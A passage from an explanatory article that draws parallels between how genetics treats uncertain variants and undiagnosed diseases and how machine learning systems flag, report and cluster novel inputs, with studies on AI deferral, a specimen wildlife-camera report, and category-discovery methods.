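Doctors can misread these results too. *The impact of VUS reclassification on reproductive decision making* (Peyser, Onel and Hershlag, 2025) cites research in which a substantial proportion of physicians did not understand what a VUS means. It also cites a heart clinic where clinicians and testing laboratories disagreed about the class of 18% of variants, and 83% of those disagreements affected patients' care. The disagreements could go in either direction, so 18% is not the rate at which doctors mistook a VUS for a pathogenic variant. For inherited heart-rhythm disorders, *Re-evaluation of variants of uncertain significance in patients with hereditary arrhythmogenic disorders* warns that a mistaken genetic diagnosis can lead a healthy person to get an implanted defibrillator they don't need.

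The opposite error is to dismiss a VUS that later proves to be pathogenic. This error is harder to count because it goes undiscovered unless someone looks at the variant again. Peyser and colleagues cite a study in which laboratories reclassified fewer than 1% of VUSs over three and a half years, but about a quarter of the reclassified variants became likely pathogenic or pathogenic. They also describe three children with adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that damages the brain. All three had the same VUS and had been conceived with eggs from the same donor. After one child died at age five, the clinic alerted the other two families, and their children received treatment. The donor's original screening did not cover this variant, so nobody had dismissed it, but the case shows how valuable information about an uncertain variant can be to other families.

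### What people do when an AI abstains

In two experiments, people who received deferred cases decided them differently than they would have if no AI were involved, contrary to what developers often assume. Their results differ on whether telling people about the deferral helps.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people to decide whether wildlife camera photographs contained an animal. Each person judged 80 difficult images on which an AI had deferred. The researchers had chosen the images so that the AI's guess was right for half of them. For each image, participants saw the AI's guess, a message that the AI had deferred, both or neither.

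People were right 58.4% of the time with no information and 61.9% when they saw only the deferral message. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Seeing the AI's guess lowered accuracy overall. Compared with no information, the guess alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Correct guesses had a smaller effect because people already tended to get those images right on their own. The researchers doubt the pattern would hold for other tasks or for experts.

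Medical decisions produced a less favourable result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each disease needed its own treatment. The clinicians first judged three cases without AI. For the later cases, one group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place. The results below cover only the predictions that the system would withhold:

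| | No AI | AI shows its prediction | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, or paid more attention to the diseases that had predictions. They missed these treatments even though everyone in the deferral group had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether a disease was present. The rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, and 2 points higher among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not design the study to compare these subgroups, and clinicians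 might have paid closer attention to real patients than to written cases.

A difference between the two tasks may explain the results. The people looking at wildlife photographs had one question to answer, so when the AI deferred, they had no other output from it to distract them. The clinicians saw a deferral for one disease next to predictions for others. A system that reports several findings therefore needs to mark clearly which ones it has not assessed.

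Abstaining can also affect how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on all of them or skipped some at random. The advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own opinion. People who felt less knowledgeable tended to accept less. The same abstention policy may therefore suit specialists better than the public.

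### Several guesses or one

Showing several possible labels may be less misleading than showing one. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label photographs with either no AI help, the AI's top guess, its top ten guesses or a conformal prediction set. On ordinary photographs, people shown the sets were no more accurate than those shown the other AI displays, and sometimes less accurate. On photographs distorted with effects such as blur or frost, the sets gave some advantage, especially when they were small.

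The distorted photographs still showed objects from the AI's known categories, so the experiment tested covariate shift. Every label in the set is wrong for a novel object. A person might still use the labels as clues, as they would a field guide that shows only related species, but the experiment did not test this.

### Wording

The words a system uses to express doubt also affect how much people rely on it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds, in more than one language, that people rely too much on overconfident models. According to Wolczynski and colleagues, Kim and others (2024) found that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", can reduce overreliance when people look up information.

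Words such as "probably" help only if they match the system's real uncertainty. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that they often don't, and that their meaning depends heavily on context. Numerical probabilities are more precise, but Bondi and colleagues point out that many people find them hard to interpret. A statement such as "25 of the last 100 flags were correct" might be easier to use than either, although none of these experiments compared the three.

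### A specimen report

Suppose that a classifier for wildlife cameras in a European forest knows 20 mammals, including badgers and foxes. It receives a clear photograph of a raccoon dog, a fox-like animal with a dark mask, which is not on its list. The system could send the following report:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of problem | Possible new category. The picture is clear, but the animal does not closely match any of the 20 listed species. The system has not assigned a species. This does not mean that the picture is empty. |
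| Nearest known categories | Badger and fox, for comparison only. The animal may be neither. (The reviewer sees this field after recording a first opinion.) |
| Grounds | The picture looks less familiar than 99% of test pictures of listed species. At this site, 25 of the last 100 flags like this one were unlisted species. |
| What would resolve it | A side view that shows the legs and tail. Check the camera's other pictures from the same minute, then ask a mammal specialist. |
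| Who acts | The site ecologist, within 14 days. Until then, leave the picture out of the species counts. |
| When someone will look again | March 1, or earlier if a similar picture arrives or the species list changes. The ecologist will send any new label to everyone who received this report. |

Not every flag needs a report this detailed. By analogy with the rule for VUSs, the system could send one when somebody has asked about the picture or when unlisted species are common at the site. It could just record the other flags, as laboratories share variants that they leave out of patients' reports. This is an inference from genetics, and a park watching for a dangerous invasive species might want to hear about every flag.

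The report gives the type of problem first because the deferral message alone helped people judge wildlife photographs. The missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' study are the reason for the explicit warning that the picture may not be empty. Clinicians in that study read an explanation only once, just before the cases with AI began. Repeating it in each report therefore seems sensible, but its effect is untested.

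The evidence for listing the nearest categories is the weakest. A single wrong guess misled people in Bondi and colleagues' experiment, while in another experiment a small set of labels helped people with distorted pictures of known objects. Hiding the labels until the reviewer has formed an opinion is meant to keep them useful as clues without letting them influence the first judgement, but neither experiment tested that order.

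The grounds include two numbers because the unfamiliarity score doesn't account for how common unlisted species are at the site. That affects what a flag means, just as a patient's symptoms affect what a genetic variant of uncertain significance means. The second number has to come from checked flags at the same site. A new camera has none yet, so its reports would have to use a figure from a similar location and be labeled accordingly.

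Evidence from genetics directly supports stating what would resolve the case. In the survey, 97% of respondents agreed that laboratories should recommend specific follow-up. But the suggestions have to be realistic. In *Insights on improving accessibility and usability of functional data*, 67% of the genetics professionals surveyed said results from laboratory experiments were rarely or never available for variants of uncertain significance. The specimen therefore starts with pictures the camera has already taken.

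A named person needs to be responsible for the review, because each review takes time and a request addressed to nobody is easy to ignore. *Framework for standardized genetic testing recommendations for chronic kidney disease in Ontario* recommends that a genetic counsellor and an expert in interpreting variants review each variant of uncertain significance, and that doctors don't base treatment on it in the meantime. Leaving the picture out of the species counts applies the same caution to wildlife data. The 14-day limit is only an example.

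The report should include a date for reviewing the case again so that it isn't forgotten. Izatt explains that laboratories don't routinely review old classifications, so a doctor may have to ask again after three to five years, or sooner if new evidence appears. A wildlife camera can collect new evidence much faster, and one more picture of the same animal may justify reopening the case.

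## How repeated unknowns become new categories

One clear picture of a raccoon dog suggests that a park's classifier lacks a category for the species, and pictures of several raccoon dogs from different cameras are a good reason to add one. Medicine has an established process for getting from one patient with an unexplained illness to a newly named disease, and developers can follow a similar process with inputs their systems have flagged as novel.

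### From a negative test to a candidate gene

An undiagnosed patient's route to a new category usually starts with a genetic test that finds no cause. *Considerations for reporting variants in novel candidate genes* (Chong, Berger and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 30% to 80% of patients still lack a precise genetic diagnosis after broad sequencing, depending on the condition and on earlier testing.

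A geneticist then describes the patient in terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of symptoms. One doctor might write "floppy" and another "poor muscle tone", but if both record the HPO term "hypotonia", a computer can match their patients. *The undiagnosed rare disease clinic program of Indiana University School of Medicine* (Liaqat, Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinic where software uses these terms to rank the patient's genetic variants and geneticists also search the data by hand.

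If no variant in a known disease gene explains the illness, the cause may lie in a gene of uncertain significance. According to Chong and colleagues, about 3,400 genes had at least moderate evidence of causing a disease in 2024, about 1,400 more had at least one published report, and about 10,500 were only predicted candidates.

Uncertainty about a gene's link to disease limits what a laboratory can conclude about a variant in that gene. If the evidence for the link is only limited, even a variant that clearly destroys the protein remains a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). If the evidence is moderate, the laboratory can classify the variant as likely pathogenic at most.

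Laboratories can't pursue every candidate, so Chong and colleagues propose criteria for choosing. One is a de novo variant (present in neither parent) in a gene where damaging variants are much rarer in the population than chance would produce, which suggests that they cause serious harm. Of 268 links between genes and diseases first reported in 2021 and 2022, 254 met at least one of the criteria. The criteria therefore catch most genes that researchers later confirm, but this result doesn't show how many of the selected genes turn out to be irrelevant. Chong and colleagues also cite a programme that followed 33 candidates. It confirmed 16, in less than three years on average, and excluded two. The other 15 were still unresolved.

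### The search for a second patient

A suspicious variant in one patient may be a coincidence. *Cross-species functional analysis of a de novo DCLK1 variant* notes that sequencing an unresolved case often turns up more than one candidate. A second, unrelated patient with similar symptoms and a variant in the same gene makes coincidence much less likely. Matchmaker Exchange, a network of databases for finding such patients, says that one more case may be enough to identify the gene.

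A laboratory submits the gene, the variant, the patient's symptoms and the suspected inheritance pattern to one of the databases. Software then searches the other databases. If someone else has submitted the same gene, the network notifies both parties, who compare their patients by email.

*Leaving no patient behind!* reports that the network holds more than 120,000 cases and 13,000 genes. About half of submitted genes get a match, but only about 15% of matches succeed. A shared gene is not enough, because patients can share one by chance. If 120,000 patients each had one candidate gene picked at random from 20,000, a new submission would match six of them on average. If only one patient in 1,000 also shared the new patient's unusual combination of symptoms, the expected number of chance matches on both would fall to 0.006.

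*Strategies to Uplift Novel Mendelian Gene Discovery for Improved Clinical Outcomes* describes a developmental disorder linked to the gene KMT2E, for which researchers found 28 of the first 38 patients through Matchmaker Exchange. But the network matches only on genes that both sides have submitted, so if two laboratories submit different genes whose proteins work together, neither receives a notice.

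Researchers can then test the variant in fruit flies, worms or zebrafish. They might remove the animal's version of the gene, or give the animal the patient's variant, and see whether it develops a similar problem. The US Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN), which links hospitals with sequencing and animal research centres, accepted 103 genes for such tests between May 2017 and June 2023. According to its *Quarterly Report* (2026), 54 of them gave positive results.

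Programmes differ in when they count a case as solved. The Indiana clinic does not base a diagnosis on a gene of uncertain significance until a journal has accepted a paper describing a group of patients. It calls a case "possibly solved" if at least two unrelated patients share the gene and several symptoms, and laboratory tests are planned or under way.

### How one patient's illness became Mitchell disease

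Mitchell Herndon, a boy from the St. Louis area, became ill at 11 or 12. *ACOX1 gain-of-function post-mortem neuropathology is distinct from ACOX1 loss-of-function* (Hubler, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes clumsiness, hearing loss and damage that spread through his spinal cord. His doctors ruled out infections, tumours, toxins, autoimmune conditions and known metabolic disorders.

The UDN sequenced Herndon's genome in 2016 and found a de novo variant in the gene ACOX1 that changed one amino acid. Baylor College of Medicine's *New insight on ACOX1-related neurodegenerative disorders* explains that this was puzzling because his symptoms differed from those of the known ACOX1 disease, which began in infancy, caused seizures and resulted from a lack of the protein. Through GeneMatcher, one of the databases in Matchmaker Exchange, the researchers found two more patients with the same de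 novo variant and very similar symptoms.

The team then compared flies that lacked the gene with flies that carried the patients' variant. The missing gene caused certain fats to build up, while the variant made the protein overactive and produced damaging oxygen compounds. A different drug helped in each case. The researchers concluded that these were two separate diseases and named the new one after Herndon.

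He died in October 2019, aged 19, after a drug related to the one that worked in flies failed to stop his illness. He was listed as an author of the first paper on the disease, according to Washington University's *Medical Advancement Donor Profile*. By 2025, doctors had identified 30 more cases. At least one later patient's diagnosis came from reanalysing a sequence that had not led to a diagnosis four years earlier.

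ACOX1 was already a disease gene, so the case doesn't fit the narrow meaning of "gene of uncertain significance." Chong and colleagues use "novel candidate gene" more broadly, to include a known disease gene that may cause a new disease. A system that checked only whether the gene was on its list might have assigned Herndon's case to the infant disease.

### What happens to patients who remain undiagnosed

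By June 30, 2026, the Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN) had evaluated 3,334 people and diagnosed 1,054 of them. It had also helped describe 97 new conditions, up from 89 in September 2025 (UDN, *Quarterly Report*, 2025). Since it had made 1,093 diagnoses in total, most were probably of diseases that someone had already described. A patient whom many specialists can't diagnose may therefore still have a known disease.

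For the other 70%, a negative result means no explanation has been found yet. The UDN can share their records through Matchmaker Exchange, and patients can choose to have a page on the UDN's website to help find others with similar conditions. The UDN had published 233 of these pages by June 2026. The Indiana clinic, where 74 of the first 100 cases were still unsolved, reanalyses genome data every two years. An Australian programme for adults sends participants their results by letter and offers a follow-up appointment, according to *Experience of the first adult-focussed undiagnosed disease program in Australia (AHA-UDP)*.

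The Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN) doesn't give every applicant a full evaluation. It reviewed only medical records for 54% of the 8,967 applications it had received, and it says such a review may still produce useful feedback.

### Why old data yield new answers

The European project Solve-RD reanalyzed existing genetic data from 6,004 families whose illnesses local experts had failed to explain. Laurie, Steyaert and colleagues (2025) report in *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses* that systematic reanalysis gave 506 families (8.4%) a diagnosis. Experts diagnosed another 249 through separate reviews, for a total of 12.6%.

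In 419 of the 506 families, the cause was a change of one letter or a short insertion or deletion. The researchers checked why earlier analyses had not identified these 461 variants as the cause:

| Reason | Variants |
|---|---|
| The gene became an established disease gene only after the family's data were submitted | 67 |
| The variant's entry in the public database ClinVar was new or had changed | 117 |
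| ClinVar already listed the variant as pathogenic, but the symptoms had not seemed to fit well enough | 70 |
| The variant was not in ClinVar, and Solve-RD's own experts judged it to be the cause | 207 |

Only 15% of these variants were in newly established disease genes, but Chong and colleagues cite studies in which such genes accounted for most diagnoses from reanalysis. The difference may be partly due to how thorough the original analyses were, because a careful first analysis misses fewer variants in known genes.

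In the remaining 87 families, new software found types of variant that earlier methods had missed. One patient's family history had pointed to the gene APC, but the routine test had no probe for the small section of the gene that was missing. Better measurement can therefore solve a case even when the list of diseases stays the same.

Experts spent an average of 43 minutes on each family, or about eight and a half hours for each new diagnosis from the systematic reanalysis. In *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases*, Wüstner, Ellwanger and colleagues (2026) report 134 further diagnoses over the next three years among the 3,788 families with neurological or neuromuscular disease. Of these, 21 came from a single discovery, that a repeated stretch of DNA in the gene FGF14 can cause loss of coordination in adults. After this discovery, researchers could check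 the stored unsolved cases for the repeat.

Most laboratories don't routinely reanalyze genomic data. Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care*, cite a survey in which only one of 28 laboratories had automated any reanalysis. Their own partly automated system at Boston Children's Hospital found candidate variants in 42 of 2,144 patients, and clinicians considered 33 of these likely causes. The hospital then had trouble reaching some patients, and some of the patients' doctors had left.

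### Can diagnostic software report that no known disease fits?

Diagnostic software compares a patient's symptoms and genetic variants with a database of known diseases, which may not include the patient's disease. Segal, McEntagart and colleagues (2026), in *Defining an approach to empower clinical geneticists to do genomic reanalysis*, tested SimulConsult, a program that covers more than 9,600 diseases. One of the researchers works for the company that makes it.

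The program always ranks some gene first, but it also gives a score for how much that gene's variant affects the diagnosis. Among 20 patients from a London hospital, the top score averaged 62.5% for the nine with a confirmed diagnosis in the data and 9.7% for the other 11. These averages make the score look like a good detector of unknown diseases. The individual results are less encouraging:

| Top score | Confirmed diagnosis in the data | No confirmed diagnosis in the data |
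|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 6 | 1 |
| Below 4% | 3 | 10 |

If the program had reported "no known disease fits" for every score below 4%, it would have done so for 13 patients, at least four of whom had a known disease. Three were the patients in the lower left of the table. The fourth had a form of muscular dystrophy, but the file of variants lacked the relevant deletion. The program had suggested testing for it based on the symptoms. A low score can therefore result from incomplete data as well as from an unlisted disease.

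High scores were sometimes wrong too. In a harder set of 20 UDN patients, the program gave one gene a score of 87% when the cause was a different gene. For another of these patients, it suggested testing for ReNU syndrome, a recently described disease that the program's curators had added to its list. Updating the list solved this case, but the program couldn't have suggested the syndrome before someone described it.

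Other tools have the same limitation. SHEPHERD (Alsentzer, Li and colleagues, *Few shot learning for phenotype-driven diagnosis of patients with rare genetic diseases*, 2025) ranked the correct gene first for 40% of a group of UDN patients. It can also describe an unfamiliar illness by its similarity to known diseases, which gives doctors a starting point but doesn't establish that the illness is new. DeepRare, a 2025 system built on language models, ranked the correct disease first in about 57% of cases when given only HPO terms. All these test patients had a diagnosis, so these figures don't show how the tools respond when no known disease fits. Testing that would require withholding some diseases from a tool, then running it on patients who have them.

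### Storing and grouping flagged inputs

A developer who wants to find new categories needs to keep the flagged inputs themselves. Stored features allow quick comparisons, but features from one version of a network may not be comparable with those from the next. Each record should also include the source, the date, the software version and any later correction.

Clustering then groups similar inputs. A common method, k-means, starts by choosing k points in feature space as provisional centres. It assigns each input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. A person then examines examples from each group and decides whether it is a new category, an unusual form of a known one or a collection of bad images.

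Medicine can use clustering as well. *Phenotypic similarity-based approach for variant prioritization for unsolved rare disease* grouped Solve-RD patients by symptoms and found pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants in 8.8% of the 725 clustered cases. Kobren, Moldovan and colleagues (2025), in *Joint, multifaceted genomic analysis enables diagnosis of diverse, ultra-rare monogenic presentations*, searched the genomes of UDN patients for genes with de novo variants in more patients than chance would predict. Both approaches can reveal connections that doctors miss when they study one patient at a time.

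Machine learning researchers study three versions of the task, which differ in what they assume about the unlabelled inputs:

| Task | Unlabelled inputs | Source of new categories |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world recognition | Known and novel inputs that arrive over time | A person labels rejected inputs |
| Novel class discovery | New categories only | Clustering |
| Generalized category discovery | A mixture of known and new categories | Clustering |

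### Open-world recognition

Bendale and Boult, who also developed OpenMax, defined open-world recognition in *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015). The system rejects unfamiliar inputs, a person labels them, and the system learns the new categories without starting again. Their method represents each category c by the average of its training examples:

familiarity(c) = 1 − d(c) ÷ τ

Here d(c) is the input's distance from the average of category c, and τ is the largest distance at which the system accepts an input. The system rejects the input if its familiarity is zero or less for every category. To add raccoon dogs, the system calculates one more average and leaves the badger and fox averages unchanged. But some fox pictures may now be closer to the raccoon dog average, so the developer still has to retest the old categories.

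This approach depends on people to name every new category. It also measures distance with features learned from the original categories, and those features may not separate the new ones.

### Novel class discovery

Novel class discovery uses labelled examples of known categories to learn which differences matter, then uses those differences to group unlabelled examples of new categories. For example, a network trained to separate many bird species may have learned to use beaks and plumage, which helps it group unfamiliar birds. Most methods assume that the number of new categories is known.

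The groups have no names, so researchers measure accuracy by pairing each group with a true category, using the pairing that makes the most assignments correct. Suppose a system divides 50 raccoon dogs and 50 jackals into two groups. The first contains 45 raccoon dogs and 10 jackals, and the second contains 5 raccoon dogs and 40 jackals. Pairing the first group with raccoon dogs and the second with jackals makes 85 of the 100 assignments correct, an accuracy of 85%.

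Fini, Sangineto and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Objective for Novel Class Discovery*, tested their method on CIFAR-100. With 80 known categories and 20 new ones, it grouped 85% of the new images correctly. With 50 known and 50 new, accuracy fell to 53% because the network had fewer known categories to learn from and more new ones to separate.

A store of flagged inputs rarely contains only novel ones. In the earlier example where 2% of inputs were novel, 490 of the 650 flagged inputs were familiar. A method that assumes they are all novel would try to form new groups from those 490 too.

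### Generalized category discovery

In *Generalized Category Discovery*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) sort unlabelled images that may belong to known or new categories. They start with a network pretrained on unlabelled images and train it to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image, and to different images with the same label. They then run k-means on all the images, keeping each labelled image in the group for its category. Unlabelled images can join these groups or form new ones.

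SimGCD, from Wen, Zhao and Qi's *Parametric Classification for Generalized Category Discovery* (2023), replaces k-means with a classifier that has an output for every category, known or new. It trains the classifier to make the same prediction for two versions of an image and adds a loss term that discourages it from putting all images into a few categories.

In these tests, about half of the categories were known. The table shows accuracy on the unlabelled images:

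| Test | 2022 method, known categories | 2022 method, new categories | SimGCD, known categories | SimGCD, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet categories | 90% | 66% | 93% | 78% |
| Bird species | 57% | 49% | 66% | 58% |
| Car models | 58% | 30% | 72% | 45% |

New categories were harder to identify than known ones in every test, especially among car models, which differ only in small details. SPTNet, a 2024 method, raised overall accuracy from SimGCD's 54% to 59% on cars and from 60% to 66% on birds. At these accuracies, a system still makes far too many errors to create categories without review.

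The results also depend on knowing the number of categories. When the 2022 method had to estimate that number, it counted 231 bird species instead of the actual 200. In practice, such an error could split males and females of one species into two categories. The pretrained network had also seen unlabeled images from the supposedly new ImageNet categories.

Newer systems both reject unfamiliar inputs and discover new categories among them. *Reason and Discovery* (2025) describes one that first rejects images whose parts aren't arranged as expected for a known category, then clusters the rejected images.

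### Adding a category without losing the old ones

If developers retrain a network only on its new category, it may stop recognizing the old ones, because training changes weights the network also needs for those categories. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

One remedy is to keep some old examples and mix them with the new ones. Another, distillation, penalizes the network for changing its predictions about the old categories:

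loss = −ln p(correct category) − λ × sum of [p_old(k) × ln p_new(k)] over the old categories

p_old is the prediction before retraining, p_new is the current prediction, and λ sets the weight given to stability. iCaRL, which Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines both remedies. In one test it stored 2,000 images in total, so the number kept per category fell from 200 with 10 categories to 20 with 100. Old categories therefore have less protection as new ones are added.

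After adding a category, developers need to reset the rejection threshold, because the old one was calibrated for a different list of categories. They should also run the new version on past inputs, including those the old version labelled confidently. In the earlier example, the detector missed 40 of 200 novel inputs. If those were raccoon dogs, they are now archived as foxes or badgers, and searching only the flagged pictures would not find them.

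### Finding unlisted uses with Clio

Clustering can also reveal categories when nobody has listed any. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to learn how people used its Claude models without having staff read private conversations.

Clio uses a language model to summarize each conversation without personal details. It converts the summaries into feature vectors, groups them with k-means, and has a language model name each group and arrange the groups into a hierarchy. Analysts can then look for groups they didn't expect. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. That result doesn't show that Clio would find a very rare use, since the clustering can merge a small group into a larger one.

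Clio revealed a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Each conversation looked harmless, but together they formed a clear pattern, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Monitoring that only sorted individual conversations into known types of abuse could have missed the network.

### How many cases justify a new category

In both fields, one case is rarely enough to establish a new category, and the cases have to be independent. Two siblings with the same variant are weaker evidence than two unrelated patients, because siblings share many other variants. Similarly, 40 pictures of one raccoon dog from one camera are a single sighting, so a park should count separate animals or sites rather than flagged pictures.

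Geneticists at different laboratories can match patients by the name of a gene, which is the same everywhere. But two parks that use different networks can't compare their feature vectors directly. They would have to share the pictures or agree on a standard description of features such as size, markings and tail length, much as doctors agree on HPO terms.

Sharing carries privacy risks, especially because an unusual combination of symptoms can help identify someone. Chong and colleagues consider the risk minimal for the basic details needed to find a match and say laboratories don't need explicit consent to share them, though they encourage openness about the practice. Matchmaker Exchange leaves each database in control of its own records and admits only authorized users. *Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons* points out that this restriction makes the data harder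 to discover. Solve-RD similarly requires researchers to apply for access to its raw data.

Clio protects privacy by leaving out groups with too few users. This suits a company studying widespread behaviour, but the same rule would not work in a search for new diseases. A system that showed only groups of at least ten patients would have left out Herndon and the two patients who matched him.
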